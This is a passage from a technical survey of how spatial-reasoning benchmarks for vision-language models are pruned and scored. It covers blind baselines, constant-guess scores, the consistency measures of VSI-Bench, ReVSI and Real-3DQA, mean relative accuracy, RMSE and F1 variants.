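The gap grew most for the two models with the highest blind scores. That makes sense if those models had learned the patterns the filters target.

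Brown and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their pruned set. Its blind score of 32.0% means that shortcuts remain, and they did not repeat the cross-validated test on it. Pruning can also create new patterns. If a filter drops all the dishwashers of typical size, the ones left are unusually large or small, and a model could learn that instead. The filters changed the mix of questions too, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. The researchers therefore present the set as a separate test, not a replacement for VSI-Bench.

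They also tried an automated version, which scores the questions, removes the most guessable ones and repeats. When run within each question type at the same removal rate, it widened the fine-tuned model's gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, less than the hand-written filters did. Which questions get flagged depends heavily on the detector. The language model and the simpler statistical model flagged 1,132 questions between them and agreed on only 68, although they flagged different numbers of questions and ranked them by different scores.

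Later papers sometimes draw stronger conclusions from the pruned set than it can support. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its 4B model falls from 62.7% on VSI-Bench to 56.4% on the pruned set and treats the small drop as a sign of genuine spatial understanding. But LLaVA-Video-7B lost 5.4 points before any fine-tuning, and InternVL3-9B lost 2.1, so a drop of 6.3 points is not unusually small. A blind score for the same model would be more informative.

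Tran Thanh (2026), in *SpatialDuet*, makes a better comparison by testing two systems on both sets. SpatialDuet, which combines two existing models, beats Cambrian-S-3B by 6.9 points on a held-out part of VSI-Bench and by 6.7 on the pruned questions from that part. Tran Thanh concludes that the gain doesn't come from non-visual shortcuts. But the largest gain on the pruned questions, 26.6 points, is on room size. Cambrian-S-3B overestimates room size by about 20%, and SpatialDuet rescales its answers with a factor fitted to labelled examples. Applying that factor doesn't require seeing the room, so a gain that remains after pruning can still be partly non-visual.

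### Filtering by what models get right

Ma and colleagues pruned SQA3D differently to make Real-3DQA. They took three 3D models (LEO, Chat-Scene and 3D-LLM) and trained a blind version of each. They removed any question that both a model and its blind version answered correctly. They also removed questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer from the text, but this eliminated only 112. Of the 3,519 questions, 1,485 remained.

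| Model | Helped to filter? | SQA3D, strict exact match | Real-3DQA, strict exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LLM | Yes | 47.8 | 7.5 |
| LEO | Yes | 49.4 | 14.3 |
| Chat-Scene | Yes | 54.4 | 17.0 |
| Chat-3D v2 | No | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| GPT4Scene | No | 60.6 | 33.1 |

Ma and colleagues take these falls as evidence that the models struggle with spatial relations once simple cues are gone. For the first three models, the method itself causes part of the fall. Suppose a model and its blind version both answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random. Both will be right on about 250 of the same questions. If those are removed, the model is right on 250 of the remaining 750, and its accuracy drops from 50% to 33%, even though the removed questions were no different from the rest.

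GPT4Scene is a fairer test because it had no part in the filtering. Chat-3D v2 had no part in it either, but it shares many developers with Chat-Scene and may make similar mistakes. GPT4Scene answered about 81% of the removed questions correctly and 33% of the rest, as calculated from its two scores. The removed questions were easier for it, but some may have been easy because the object was large and close. Brown and colleagues avoided the score drop built into this kind of filtering by filtering on answer statistics and comparing the result with random removal.

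Real-3DQA also contains text shortcuts. LEO still scores 13.6% by refined exact match without 3D input, compared with 19.1% with it. On a similar selection from ScanQA, the scores are 5.9% without 3D input and 6.1% with it, so the input makes almost no difference there.

Ma and colleagues also changed the training to give more weight to words in the correct answer to which a blind model assigns low probability. This raised LEO's refined score on Real-3DQA from 19.1% to 29.3% and Chat-Scene's from 22.1% to 33.9%. On the full SQA3D, Chat-Scene fell from 57.2% to 48.9%. The blind model had correctly answered 413 of the 591 questions on which Chat-Scene went from right to wrong, so Ma and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a loss of shortcuts.

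The retrained models may have improved on Real-3DQA by making better use of the room, but they could also have learned just to avoid the obvious answer. That answer is wrong for many of the benchmark's questions, and the new training rewards answers that a blind model finds unlikely. The paper does report that the retrained models pay more attention to 3D tokens, but attention to an input doesn't guarantee good use of it. A better check would be to shuffle the retrained models' 3D input, which should lower their scores sharply if they have learned to use the room.

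### Three questions about one object

Huang and colleagues checked the labels by asking people to answer a sample of 100 existing questions again. The new answers matched the stored ones 62% of the time on ScanQA and 80% on SQA3D. On 100 ScanRefer descriptions, people picked the intended object 69% of the time. After the researchers rewrote the descriptions, people found every object, and the score of PQ3D, a 3D model, rose from 63% to 70% with no change to the model.

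These samples are small, with a margin of error of up to ten points. A model trained on ScanQA can also learn how its annotators tend to phrase things, so it could score above 62% without understanding rooms better.

The Beacon3D benchmark, by Huang and colleagues, covers 837 objects in 30 scanned scenes. Annotators wrote three descriptions and three questions for each object, and two reviewers checked each one. Besides the usual average over questions, Huang and colleagues report the share of objects for which a model answers all three questions correctly. Scores are much lower on this second measure. Chat-Scene's, for example, falls from 45.8% to 7.8%.

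Much of that drop comes from requiring three correct answers in a row. A model that is right 45.8% of the time, with each answer independent of the others, would get all three right 9.6% of the time (0.458³). The table below adds this figure to the published results. GPT-4o received a text list of the objects with their positions and attributes instead of a scan, so it was not blind in the usual sense.

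| Model and task | Average | Expected if answers were unrelated | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-Scene, questions | 45.8 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| SceneVerse, questions | 40.3 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| 3D-VisTA, questions | 35.3 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o with object list, questions | 57.1 | 18.6 | 20.2 |
| Chat-Scene, finding objects | 62.7 | 24.6 | 44.3 |
| PQ3D, finding objects | 76.1 | 44.1 | 57.2 |

The comparison is rough, because the question averages include partial credit from a judge model and the object-finding averages include some easier descriptions. Still, the two tasks seem to differ. Models that find an object from one description usually find it from the others, so the all-three score stays well above the expected figure. With questions, a right answer about an object does little to predict whether the next answer will be right. Huang and colleagues conclude that models lack a full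 understanding of objects, and this pattern is better evidence for that than the size of the drop. However, the three questions can ask about different things. A model may know a chair's colour but not what stands beside it, in which case its knowledge is incomplete but not inconsistent.

Rewording a question is a purer test of consistency. When the researchers rephrased SQA3D questions, 16% of PQ3D's predictions changed from right to wrong.

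### Right answer, wrong object

Huang and colleagues also pair each question with a description that contains its answer. If the description is "the grey chair next to the corner table", the question might ask what colour the chair next to the corner table is. The model has to find the object from the description and, separately, answer the question. In a first experiment with PQ3D on the rewritten ScanRefer descriptions, the results per 100 pairs were:

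| | Right object | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 40 | 14 |
| Wrong answer | 24 | 22 |

PQ3D answered 54 questions correctly, but in 14 of those cases it had picked the wrong object. Huang and colleagues attribute these 14 to shortcuts. In another 24 cases, PQ3D picked the right object but answered incorrectly, which they attribute to poor question-answering skills.

The table also shows how closely the two abilities are linked. PQ3D answered correctly 63% of the time when it found the object (40 of 64) and 39% of the time when it didn't (14 of 36). If finding and answering were unrelated, about 19 of the 54 right answers would have come with the wrong object. Only 14 did, so finding the object helps, but a model that always relied on the object would have close to none.

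Not all of the 14 are necessarily shortcuts. PQ3D may have picked the wrong one of two grey chairs and still given the right colour, or guessed correctly on a question with few plausible answers. The paper also notes that the separate test of finding objects is only a stand-in for what the model does internally when it answers a question. The analysis excludes LEO, which had no built-in way to mark objects, because the paper's adapted versions of it did so badly. Some other scores give credit only when both the answer and the box are right, which excludes correct answers with wrong boxes but doesn't explain how the model reached them.

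On Beacon3D, models identified the wrong object in close to half of the cases where they answered correctly. We would see the same result if the models found the right object half the time and their answers were unrelated to whether they found it, so this figure should be reported alongside the overall rate of finding the right object.

### Four viewpoints

Ma and colleagues test consistency by turning the observer. A question such as "What is on my right?" stays the same, but the description of the direction the observer faces changes by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the reference answer changes with it. GPT-4o-mini drafted the new versions from lists of the objects in each room. Reviewers corrected or discarded the faulty versions and kept 750 questions with four viewpoints each.

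The Viewpoint Rotation Score (VRS) is the mean of four percentages: the share of questions with at least one, at least two, at least three and all four viewpoints right. For GPT4Scene, the best of the five models, these are 55.5%, 14.3%, 2.5% and 0.5%:

VRS = (55.5 + 14.3 + 2.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 18.2

VRS equals plain accuracy over all 3,000 versions, although Ma and colleagues describe it as stricter than standard scores because it penalizes inconsistent answers. A question with two viewpoints right counts towards "at least one" and "at least two" but adds nothing to the other two percentages, so it contributes 2/4. In general, a question with c viewpoints right contributes c/4, which is its ordinary accuracy. Two models with the same number of right answers therefore get the same VRS, whether those answers cluster on a few questions or are spread over many.

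Any information about consistency is therefore in the separate percentages, above all the last one. If GPT4Scene really understood 18.2% of the questions and failed the rest, all four percentages would be 18.2. If each answer had an independent 18.2% chance of being right, they would be very close to the actual results:

| Viewpoints right | GPT4Scene | Unrelated answers | Full consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
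| At least one | 55.5 | 55.2 | 18.2 |
| At least two | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.2 |
| At least three | 2.5 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| All four | 0.5 | 0.1 | 18.2 |

Low accuracy with unrelated answers across viewpoints would produce nearly the same fall from 55.5% to 0.5%, so the fall alone doesn't show that turning the viewpoint breaks the model. It is more telling that GPT4Scene can answer only about four of the 750 questions (0.5%) from every viewpoint.

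A model can even score higher on the first percentage by ignoring the viewpoint. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to vary the answer after each turn where possible. If all four references differ, a model that always gives the same one of them gets exactly one viewpoint right. It would score 100% on "at least one", 0% on the rest and 25% on VRS, which is higher than any of the five models. LEO's insensitivity to the viewpoint description suggests this could happen in practice.

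Even a careful person would score below 100% on all four, because a correct answer sometimes differs from the reference. If people matched each reference 80% of the time, as they did on SQA3D, and their mismatches were independent, they would match all four on 41% of the questions.

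## Scoring distances, sizes and counts

Exact match is too strict for distances, so evaluators score them by the size of the error. The distance from a chair to a table might be 2.00 metres by tape measure but 1.97 metres in a 3D scan of the same room. Exact match would mark an answer of 2.0 metres right or wrong depending on which measurement was the reference.

### Fixed tolerances and squared errors

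The simplest method is to accept any answer within a fixed percentage of the reference. Mallahnezhad and colleagues give the example of SpatialRGPT, a model for questions about image regions, whose developers accept answers within 25% of the true value. If the true distance is 2 metres, anything from 1.5 to 2.5 metres passes. The result is easy to interpret, but an answer of 1.51 metres gets the same full credit as the exact answer, while 1.49 metres gets none, just as an answer of 0 metres would.

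Root mean square error (RMSE) keeps the size of each error. With ŷ for the prediction and y for the reference, it is

RMSE = √( ((ŷ₁ − y₁)² + … + (ŷ_N − y_N)²) / N )

Root mean square error (RMSE) is in metres, and lower is better. Because it squares each error, large errors get most of the weight. If a model is 0.24 metres off on nine questions and 10 metres off on a tenth, its RMSE is 3.2 metres, while its mean absolute error (the average size of the errors) is 1.2 metres.

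Gholami and colleagues test distance estimation in the street scenes of Ego3D-Bench with both RMSE and multiple-choice accuracy. The two scores can move in opposite directions. When they gave Qwen2.5-32B a text map of the objects' estimated positions, its accuracy on distances between objects rose from 40.7% to 62.6%, but its RMSE worsened from 10.4 to 15.9 metres. A few very large errors could produce that pattern.

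### Mean relative accuracy

Yang and colleagues introduced mean relative accuracy (MRA) with VSI-Bench. It starts from the relative error, which is the error divided by the true value, and tests it against ten limits:

MRA = (1/10) × Σ 1[ |ŷ − y| / y < 1 − θ ], for θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The limits on the relative error are 50%, 45% and so on down to 5%, and an answer earns a tenth of a point for each limit its error is below. A model's score on a task is the average of its scores on the questions.

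The same error of 24 cm can earn almost nothing or full marks:

| True distance | Relative error | Limits met | MRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 48% | 50% only | 0.1 |
| 2 m | 12% | 15% to 50% | 0.8 |
| 6 m | 4% | All ten | 1.0 |

This suits a person describing a room, who would hardly notice an error of 24 cm in 6 metres, but is less suitable for a robot arm, because a reach that is 24 cm off fails at any distance.

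Any answer that is off by half the true value or more scores zero. If the true distance is 2 metres, answers of 1, 3 and 50 metres all score zero, although 1 is wrong by a factor of 2 and 3 by a factor of only 1.5. A fixed guess of 2 metres earns some credit for every true distance between 1.33 and 4 metres, a threefold range, which helps a model that ignores the visual input.

The formula divides by the true value, so MRA is undefined when that value is zero. For any other true value, a prediction of zero scores zero, because its relative error is 100%.

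Developers can also tune answers to the formula. Tran Thanh samples 16 extra answers to each numerical question and picks the candidate with the highest total MRA against the others. In one example, the true value is 113 cm. The model's first answer, 160 cm, scores 0.2, while the answer picked by the procedure, 145 cm, scores 0.5. The procedure added about one point to the overall VSI-Bench score without any training. The gain is partly real, since the new answer is closer to the truth, but it comes from making better use of the model's guesses, not from perceiving the room more accurately.

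### Partial credit for counts

VSI-Bench also uses MRA for counting. If a room has three chairs and a model answers 2, the relative error is 33% and the score is 0.4. With two chairs, an answer of 3 is off by 50% and scores 0. With ten chairs, an answer of 9 scores 0.8. Partial credit makes sense for a full lecture hall, where an estimate is useful, but it makes less sense for three chairs, where most people would call an answer of 2 wrong.

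Other counting tests give no partial credit, so a count that is off by one scores zero. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) uses exact match on five counting benchmarks, and *CountVideoBench* (2026) uses it for counting objects in videos. On a sample of 104 videos, people averaged 90.8%, while the best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and LLaVA-Video-7B, scored 26.9%. People and models saw the same ten frames from each video, but people had no time limit. The sample contains each of 26 counts equally often, so a model that always gave the same number would score 3.8%.

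Exact match and average error can rank models differently. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports both for counting dots in images. Qwen3-VL-8B counts the dots correctly in 52% of images and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 36%, but Qwen's average error is larger, at 5.0 dots compared with 2.0. When Flash-Lite reasons step by step, its accuracy rises to 58%, but its average error also rises, to 4.7 dots. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash counts correctly in every image, so it scores perfectly on both measures.

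### Always answering "2"

*ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of VSI-Bench, reports that always answering "2" scores 62.1 on the original counting questions. GPT-5.2 scores 57.1 and Gemini 3 Pro scores 45.3.

The answer is "2" in 53% of the questions, so exact match would give this strategy 53%. The other nine points are partial credit. VSI-Bench has no counting questions about objects that occur only once, and a "2" scores zero when the true count is 4 or more, so the partial credit must all come from questions where the answer is 3. Each of those scores 0.4, so they would have to make up about 23% of the total.

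The comparison with GPT-5.2 is uncertain because ReVSI, to save money, tested the proprietary models on VSI-Bench's official small subset, which has only 50 questions per task. The margin of error for one task can therefore reach 14 points. GPT-5.2's five-point deficit is well within that margin, but Gemini 3 Pro's 17-point deficit exceeds it.

Constant-guess baselines can also change which tasks look hard. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) has a series of questions that should get harder, but every model scores higher on the fifth than on the fourth. Always giving the most common answer gets 27.5% on the fourth question and 41.4% on the fifth, and after correction for this the intended order returns. The same can be done for VSI-Bench with the formula for chance-adjusted accuracy, using the constant-guess score as the chance level. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-32B:

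| Task | Score | Constant guess | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object size | 76.6 | 29.9 | 0.67 |
| Counting | 74.0 | 62.1 | 0.31 |
| Room size | 70.8 | 33.1 | 0.56 |
| Absolute distance | 57.0 | 32.0 | 0.37 |

Counting drops from the model's second-best numerical task to its worst.

### New labels and new questions

VSI-Bench takes its answers from 3D scans that other researchers made and labelled for different purposes. ReVSI checked every question on counting, object size and room size by hand. It found objects clearly visible in the video but missing from the scan's labels, objects with the wrong name, and doors and windows with physically impossible heights. Room areas were often wrong because the scans were noisy or because open spaces such as libraries had no clear boundary. Some counts were ambiguous because, for example, shoes can be counted singly or in pairs.

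A label that is correct for a whole video can also be wrong for the frames a model receives. VSI-Bench's answers describe the whole video, but many models see only 16 to 64 frames. With 16 frames, the stored count is right for 77% of the counting questions, and both objects are visible for only 77% of the distance questions. With 64 frames, the figures are 94% and 97%.

The new benchmark has 381 scenes with freshly labelled objects and separate answers for 16, 32, 64 and all frames. The rankings changed considerably. The last two columns below are averages over the seven tasks that both benchmarks share, calculated from the published task scores. (The VSI-Bench averages that *ReVSI* prints for the proprietary models are higher, apparently because they include an eighth task.)

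| Model | Counting, VSI-Bench | Counting, ReVSI | Seven tasks, VSI-Bench | Seven tasks, ReVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.0 | 46.9 | 61.8 | 53.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.9 | 43.8 | 60.8 | 54.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.7 | 43.3 | 55.4 | 47.9 |
| Constant guess | 62.1 | 52.2 | 36.9 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 56.2 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.6 | 65.7 | 51.6 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 60.1 | 57.2 | 60.9 |

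On counting, the three open models go from well above the proprietary ones to well below them, and below the constant guess.

Better labels are only part of the reason. Half of ReVSI's counting score comes from a new kind of question that asks for the total of two types of object, such as chairs and tables together. Among the open models, Qwen3-VL-32B scores 62.4 on the familiar questions about one type and 31.4 on the new ones, and InternVL3.5-38B scores 67.6 and 19.9. Among the proprietary models, GPT-5.2 scores 68.6 and 43.8, and Gemini 3 Pro scores 58.3 and 61.9. Most of the open models' fall therefore comes from the new questions. The two Gemini models improved on the familiar questions too, so the new questions alone don't explain their rise.

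Distance scores mostly went up in ReVSI, which removed distances under 1 metre and added longer ones. ReVSI attributes the higher scores to MRA's leniency at long range. But its own analysis of Qwen3-VL-32B finds that the model's MRA stays stable as distance grows, because its errors grow too, so longer distances alone wouldn't raise its score. The constant-guess baseline also rose, from 32.0 to 40.1, which puts GPT-5.2's 41.5 barely above it.

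### Smaller gains from spatial training

Models trained specifically on spatial questions improve much less on ReVSI than on VSI-Bench. The table gives each model's gain over the model it started from, again averaged over the shared tasks. Spatial-MLLM receives only 16 frames, so its average covers five tasks.

| Model | Gain on VSI-Bench | Gain on ReVSI |
|---|---|---|
| VLM3R-7B | +27.5 | +19.3 |
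| VST-7B-SFT | +25.4 | +13.8 |
| Spatial-MLLM-4B, 820,000 training examples | +24.1 | +17.2 |
| Spatial-MLLM-4B, 135,000 training examples | +20.6 | +16.8 |
| SpaceR-7B | +5.5 | −3.4 |

Training Spatial-MLLM on six times as much data raised its score by 3.5 points on VSI-Bench and 0.4 points on ReVSI. *ReVSI* attributes the difference to noisy training labels, most of which were produced by the same process as VSI-Bench's, and to reliance on what is typical for each kind of object.

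Another cause seems to be that some models have fit the questions in their training data so closely that they answer a changed question as if it were the original. VSI-Bench asks which object is closest, and ReVSI also asks which is farthest. Cambrian-S-7B gets 67.4% on "closest" and 6.7% on "farthest", where random guessing would give about 24%. A model that far below chance is probably still picking the closest object. Similarly, VLM3R-7B gets 84.3% on direction questions in which the observer faces an object and 14.6% on those in which the observer faces away from it.

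### Videos without the objects

ReVSI also uses videos in which the correct count is zero because every frame showing the object in question has been removed. MRA is undefined here, so ReVSI uses exact match over 997 questions. In a second version, all the frames are black.

| | Object removed | Black frames |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.0 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.3 | 94.0 |
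| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.8 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.5 | 100.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 14.7 | 17.7 |
| SpaceR-7B | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| VST-7B-SFT | 1.1 | 0.4 |

SpaceR and VST both started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so spatial training took away most of an ability that the original model had. *ReVSI* concludes that the specialized models systematically disregard their visual input. That may be too strong, because VSI-Bench's counting questions never have the answer 0 or 1, and models trained on similar questions may have learned that zero is never right. They could still count chairs correctly when there are some. This explanation fits InternVL3.5's answers to black frames less well, since it consistently answers "2", the most common answer in VSI-Bench.

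When the team replaced the real videos with black ones, InternVL3.5-8B's score for object size fell from 65.0 to 50.3, so more than three quarters of its score is available from the question alone. One fixed guess for all objects would score only 16.6, so the model must be using the object's name to estimate a typical size. Such estimates can score well under MRA because any answer within 25% of the truth earns at least half a point. The model scored 50.3 on black videos even though the prompt told it to answer from visual evidence and the team had already removed many objects of typical size.

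Qwen3-VL-8B scores 65.3 on the real frames and 0.7 on the black ones, so its answers evidently change when there is nothing to see. That doesn't prove that it measures visible objects, because it might recognize a refrigerator in the video and then give the usual height of one.

### Average sizes in the prompt

*Beyond 3D VQAs* tests how well a model can score when it gets typical sizes along with the video. The researchers averaged the object and room sizes in VSI-Bench's own answers, then gave two LLaVA video models these averages in the prompt, such as 181 cm for a sofa and 20.5 square metres for a room. Neither model had spatial training, and the researchers compared their results with those of VLM-3R, which did. The constant-guess column comes from *ReVSI*, and all scores are MRA on a scale from 0 to 1.

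| Task | Constant guess | 7B model | 7B with averages | 72B model | 72B with averages | VLM-3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Room size | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Absolute distance | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper concludes that simple statistics solve a large part of the benchmark. This is convincing for object size, where the scores with averages are close to the 61.4% that Brown and colleagues got from a statistical model without any video. For room size, the 7B model scores only slightly above a constant guess, and VLM-3R scores far higher than both.

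The distance gain is the largest and the hardest to interpret. The prompt gives average object sizes, which don't directly reveal how far a sofa is from a door. A model could use the sofa's length as a ruler to judge the gap in the video, which would be real spatial reasoning. But the 7B model also started below the constant guess, so part of its gain may come from giving more plausible numbers. Repeating the test with black frames would separate these explanations.

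SpaceR's score drops on ReVSI, even though ReVSI keeps most of VSI-Bench's tasks. The drop is consistent with the losses the paper reports for SpaceR on other spatial tests.

The paper's own method trains models to match points between video frames rather than to answer spatial questions. The summary reports a gain of 29.0 points on VSI-Bench, but that gain is for one model on counting questions alone. That model's score rose from 23.5 to 52.5, still almost ten points below the score from always answering "2".

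### Comparing and averaging the scores

Mallahnezhad and colleagues point out that a looser tolerance can raise a score with no change in the model. Changing the tolerance can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A is 22% off on every question, while model B is exactly right on 70% of the questions and more than 50% off on the rest. With a tolerance of 25%, A scores 100% and B scores 70%. With MRA, A drops to 60% and B stays at 70%. Converting one score into the other requires the individual answers.

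Even the formula for MRA varies. Yang and colleagues require the error to be below each limit, while Tran Thanh also accepts an error equal to the limit. This rarely matters for distances, but the error in a count often equals a limit exactly. If the true count is 2, an answer of 3 scores 0 under the first rule and 0.1 under the second.

VSI-Bench's overall score mixes MRA with multiple-choice accuracy. It is the plain average of eight task scores, four of each kind, as *ReTAC* (2026) describes for the pruned version of the benchmark. VSI-Bench has 288 room-size questions and 953 object-size questions, so one room-size question counts more than three times as much as one object-size question. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) instead averages two figures, one accuracy for all multiple-choice questions and one MRA for all numerical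 questions. If both are averages over questions, Tran Thanh's system would score about 66 this way, compared with 64 under the usual method.

Human scores also differ between the two halves. People average 79% on VSI-Bench and score between 94% and 100% on counting and the four multiple-choice tasks, so their average on distance, object size and room size must be only about 50%. In ReVSI's comparison, Qwen3-VL-32B averages 68% on those three measurement tasks and 51% on the three multiple-choice tasks. Its overall score of 61.8% combines measurements that are better than people's with layout answers that are correct about half as often as people's.

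Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the two kinds of score separate. Their summary table includes only the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, where GPT-5 scores 36.3 and people score 95.1 after adjustment for chance. But they found that GPT-5 had reached human level on measurement.

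## Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy measures how often a model is right but not what kind of mistakes it makes. Precision and recall separate wrong inclusions from omissions. Suppose a model has to pick out all the chairs to the left of a table. There are five, and the model returns four objects, three of which are correct. Those three are true positives (TP), the wrong object is a false positive (FP), and the two missed chairs are false negatives (FN).

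Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 3/4 = 0.75

Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 3/5 = 0.60

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 6/9 = 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. If the model returned all 100 objects in the building, its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.05. The arithmetic mean would be 0.53, a high score for a model that made no selection, but F1 would be only 0.10.

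The survey by Liu and colleagues lists F1 as a classification score. Spatial tests also use it to compare the words in short answers and to score sets of boxes.

### Yes-or-no relations

On a yes-or-no test, the evaluator has to choose which answer counts as positive, and the usual choice is "yes". If a test has 100 questions such as "Is the chair to the left of the table?" and the correct answer to half of them is "yes", a model that always says "yes" has 50 true positives, 50 false positives and no false negatives. Its accuracy is 0.5, but its F1 is 0.67. A model that always says "no" has the same accuracy but an F1 of 0.

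Some real models answer "yes" almost every time. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, a balanced test of whether an object is in a picture. On its questions about common objects, LLaVA answered "yes" 99% of the time and scored 50.0% in accuracy and 66.5% in F1. MiniGPT-4 scored 67.8% and 66.9%, so its 18-point lead in accuracy shrinks to 0.4 points in F1. POPE doesn't test relations, but *RECAP* (2026) reports a similar bias on two tests that do. InternVL and LLaVA models answered "yes" to 76–93% of the questions, while Qwen3-VL-8B did so for 45–53%.

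F1 is lenient here because it ignores true negatives, the correct "no" answers. If the test gained 1,000 false statements and the model rejected them all, its accuracy would rise but its F1 would stay the same. Ignoring true negatives makes sense for boxes, because there is no way to count all the boxes a model correctly didn't draw. But on a yes-or-no question, a correct "no" can take as much spatial skill as a correct "yes".

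*SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira et al., 2026) reports both scores on 895 questions about relations in photographs, 566 of which have the answer "yes". The paper labels its F1 column macro-F1, the average of F1 for "yes" and F1 for "no", but the numbers match F1 for "yes" alone. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 for "yes" | F1 for "no" | Average of the two |
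|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1-9B | 81.3 | 84.5 | 76.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9 | 85.2 | 71.7 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2 | 78.4 | 61.0 | 69.7 |
| Always "yes" | 63.2 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 38.7 |

GLM-4.1-9B scores higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on accuracy but lower on F1 for "yes". GLM answered "yes" 511 times and Claude about 600 times, and F1 for "yes" doesn't count GLM's extra correct "no" answers. GPT-5.4 beats the constant answer by nine points on accuracy but by less than one on F1.

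F1 can also rise sharply just because a model gives positive answers more often. In *Explainable and Resource-Efficient Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs for Decision-Critical Applications*, Jain, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) added a list of object positions to the prompts of several models. On VSR, a set of true and false statements about photographs, the F1 of a small model, BLIP-Base, rose from 0.05 to 0.53, and its accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.54. The first F1 was so low because the model had correctly identified only 3% of the true statements. The published scores imply that about 54% of the statements are true, so always answering "true" would give the same accuracy as the improved model, 0.54, and a higher F1, 0.70.

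### Several relations at once

Some questions have more than one correct label. *SpartQA* (Mirzaee, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues, 2021) includes questions about the relation between two objects in a scene described in text, and one object can be both to the left of another and above it. The paper's models predict separately whether each label applies and return every label with a positive prediction.

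If the reference is {left, above}, the incomplete answer {left} scores zero on exact match and 0.67 on F1, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. The answer {left, right, above, below} also gets an F1 of 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, although it is contradictory and uninformative. Mirzaee and colleagues remove such contradictions before scoring. F1 alone would penalize them no more than a harmless omission.

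In spatial role labelling, a model marks the parts of a sentence that express a spatial relation. In "the chair is to the left of the table", the chair is the trajector (the object being located), the table is the landmark, and "to the left of" is the spatial indicator. F1 suits this task because it ignores true negatives. Most stretches of text have no role, so a score that counted them would always be high. A model that swaps the chair and the table reverses the meaning, but it still gets an F1 of 1 if the scoring checks only which words were marked. If the roles must match too, only the indicator is correct, and F1 drops to 0.33.

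### Common and rare relations

An evaluator can combine results from several labels in two ways. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so every label has equal weight. Micro F1 is the F1 score calculated from the total true positives, false positives and false negatives across all labels, so common labels have more weight.

Suppose the answer is "left" for 90 of 100 questions and "behind" for the other ten. Model A always outputs "left". Model B is right on 80 of the "left" questions and eight of the "behind" questions, and outputs the other label when it is wrong.

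| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for "left" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| F1 for "behind" | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Micro F1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Micro F1 gives a higher score to the model that never predicts "behind". When every question has one reference label and one predicted label, micro F1 equals accuracy, as *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) explains. Each wrong answer is a false positive for one label and a false negative for another, so precision and recall are equal.

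Macro averages have the opposite weakness, because a few questions in rare categories can change them a lot. *SpatialChain* lists 314 test questions under "left" and three under "behind". If we average the accuracies for its eight relation categories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets 90.0% and GLM-4.1-9B gets 78.8%, although GLM is slightly ahead over all the questions. Five questions about "behind", "below" and "next to" account for more than the whole gap.

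Mirzaee and colleagues used F1 to check a disappointing result on their yes-or-no questions, where always giving the most common answer had the highest accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 53.6 | 35 |
| BERT | 45.4 | 50 |
| BERT, further trained on SpartQA's stories | 51.5 | 53 |
| BERT, further trained on SpartQA's questions | 47.4 | 48 |

They conclude that the models do better than the constant answer. The constant answer's score of 35 fits a macro average over "yes" and "no", with an F1 of 70 for the label it always gives and zero for the other. Tossing a coin would score about 50 by the same measure. The F1 scores show that the models vary their answers, but not that they understand the stories.

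The average F1 also depends on which labels it includes. On the spatial questions of BLINK, a test of visual perception, Jain and colleagues report as their headline result that their method raised Qwen2.5-VL's F1 from 0.496 to 0.727. Accuracy fell from 0.748 to 0.727. An F1 near 0.5 is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 0.75 unless one answer is much more common than the other. A likely explanation is that at least one reply was neither "yes" nor "no" and the scoring program counted it as a third label with an F1 of zero. If the average covered only "yes" and "no", the initial F1 would be about 0.74, and the gain would disappear.

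Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that evaluators use two different formulas for macro F1. Some average the per-class F1 scores, while others average precision and recall across classes first and then take the harmonic mean. The results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank models differently. Suppose 98 answers are "left" and two are "behind", and a model predicts "left" for two of the 98 and "behind" for everything else. Its accuracy is 4%, but its macro F1 is 0.04 under the first formula and 0.51 under the second.

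### Words shared between short answers

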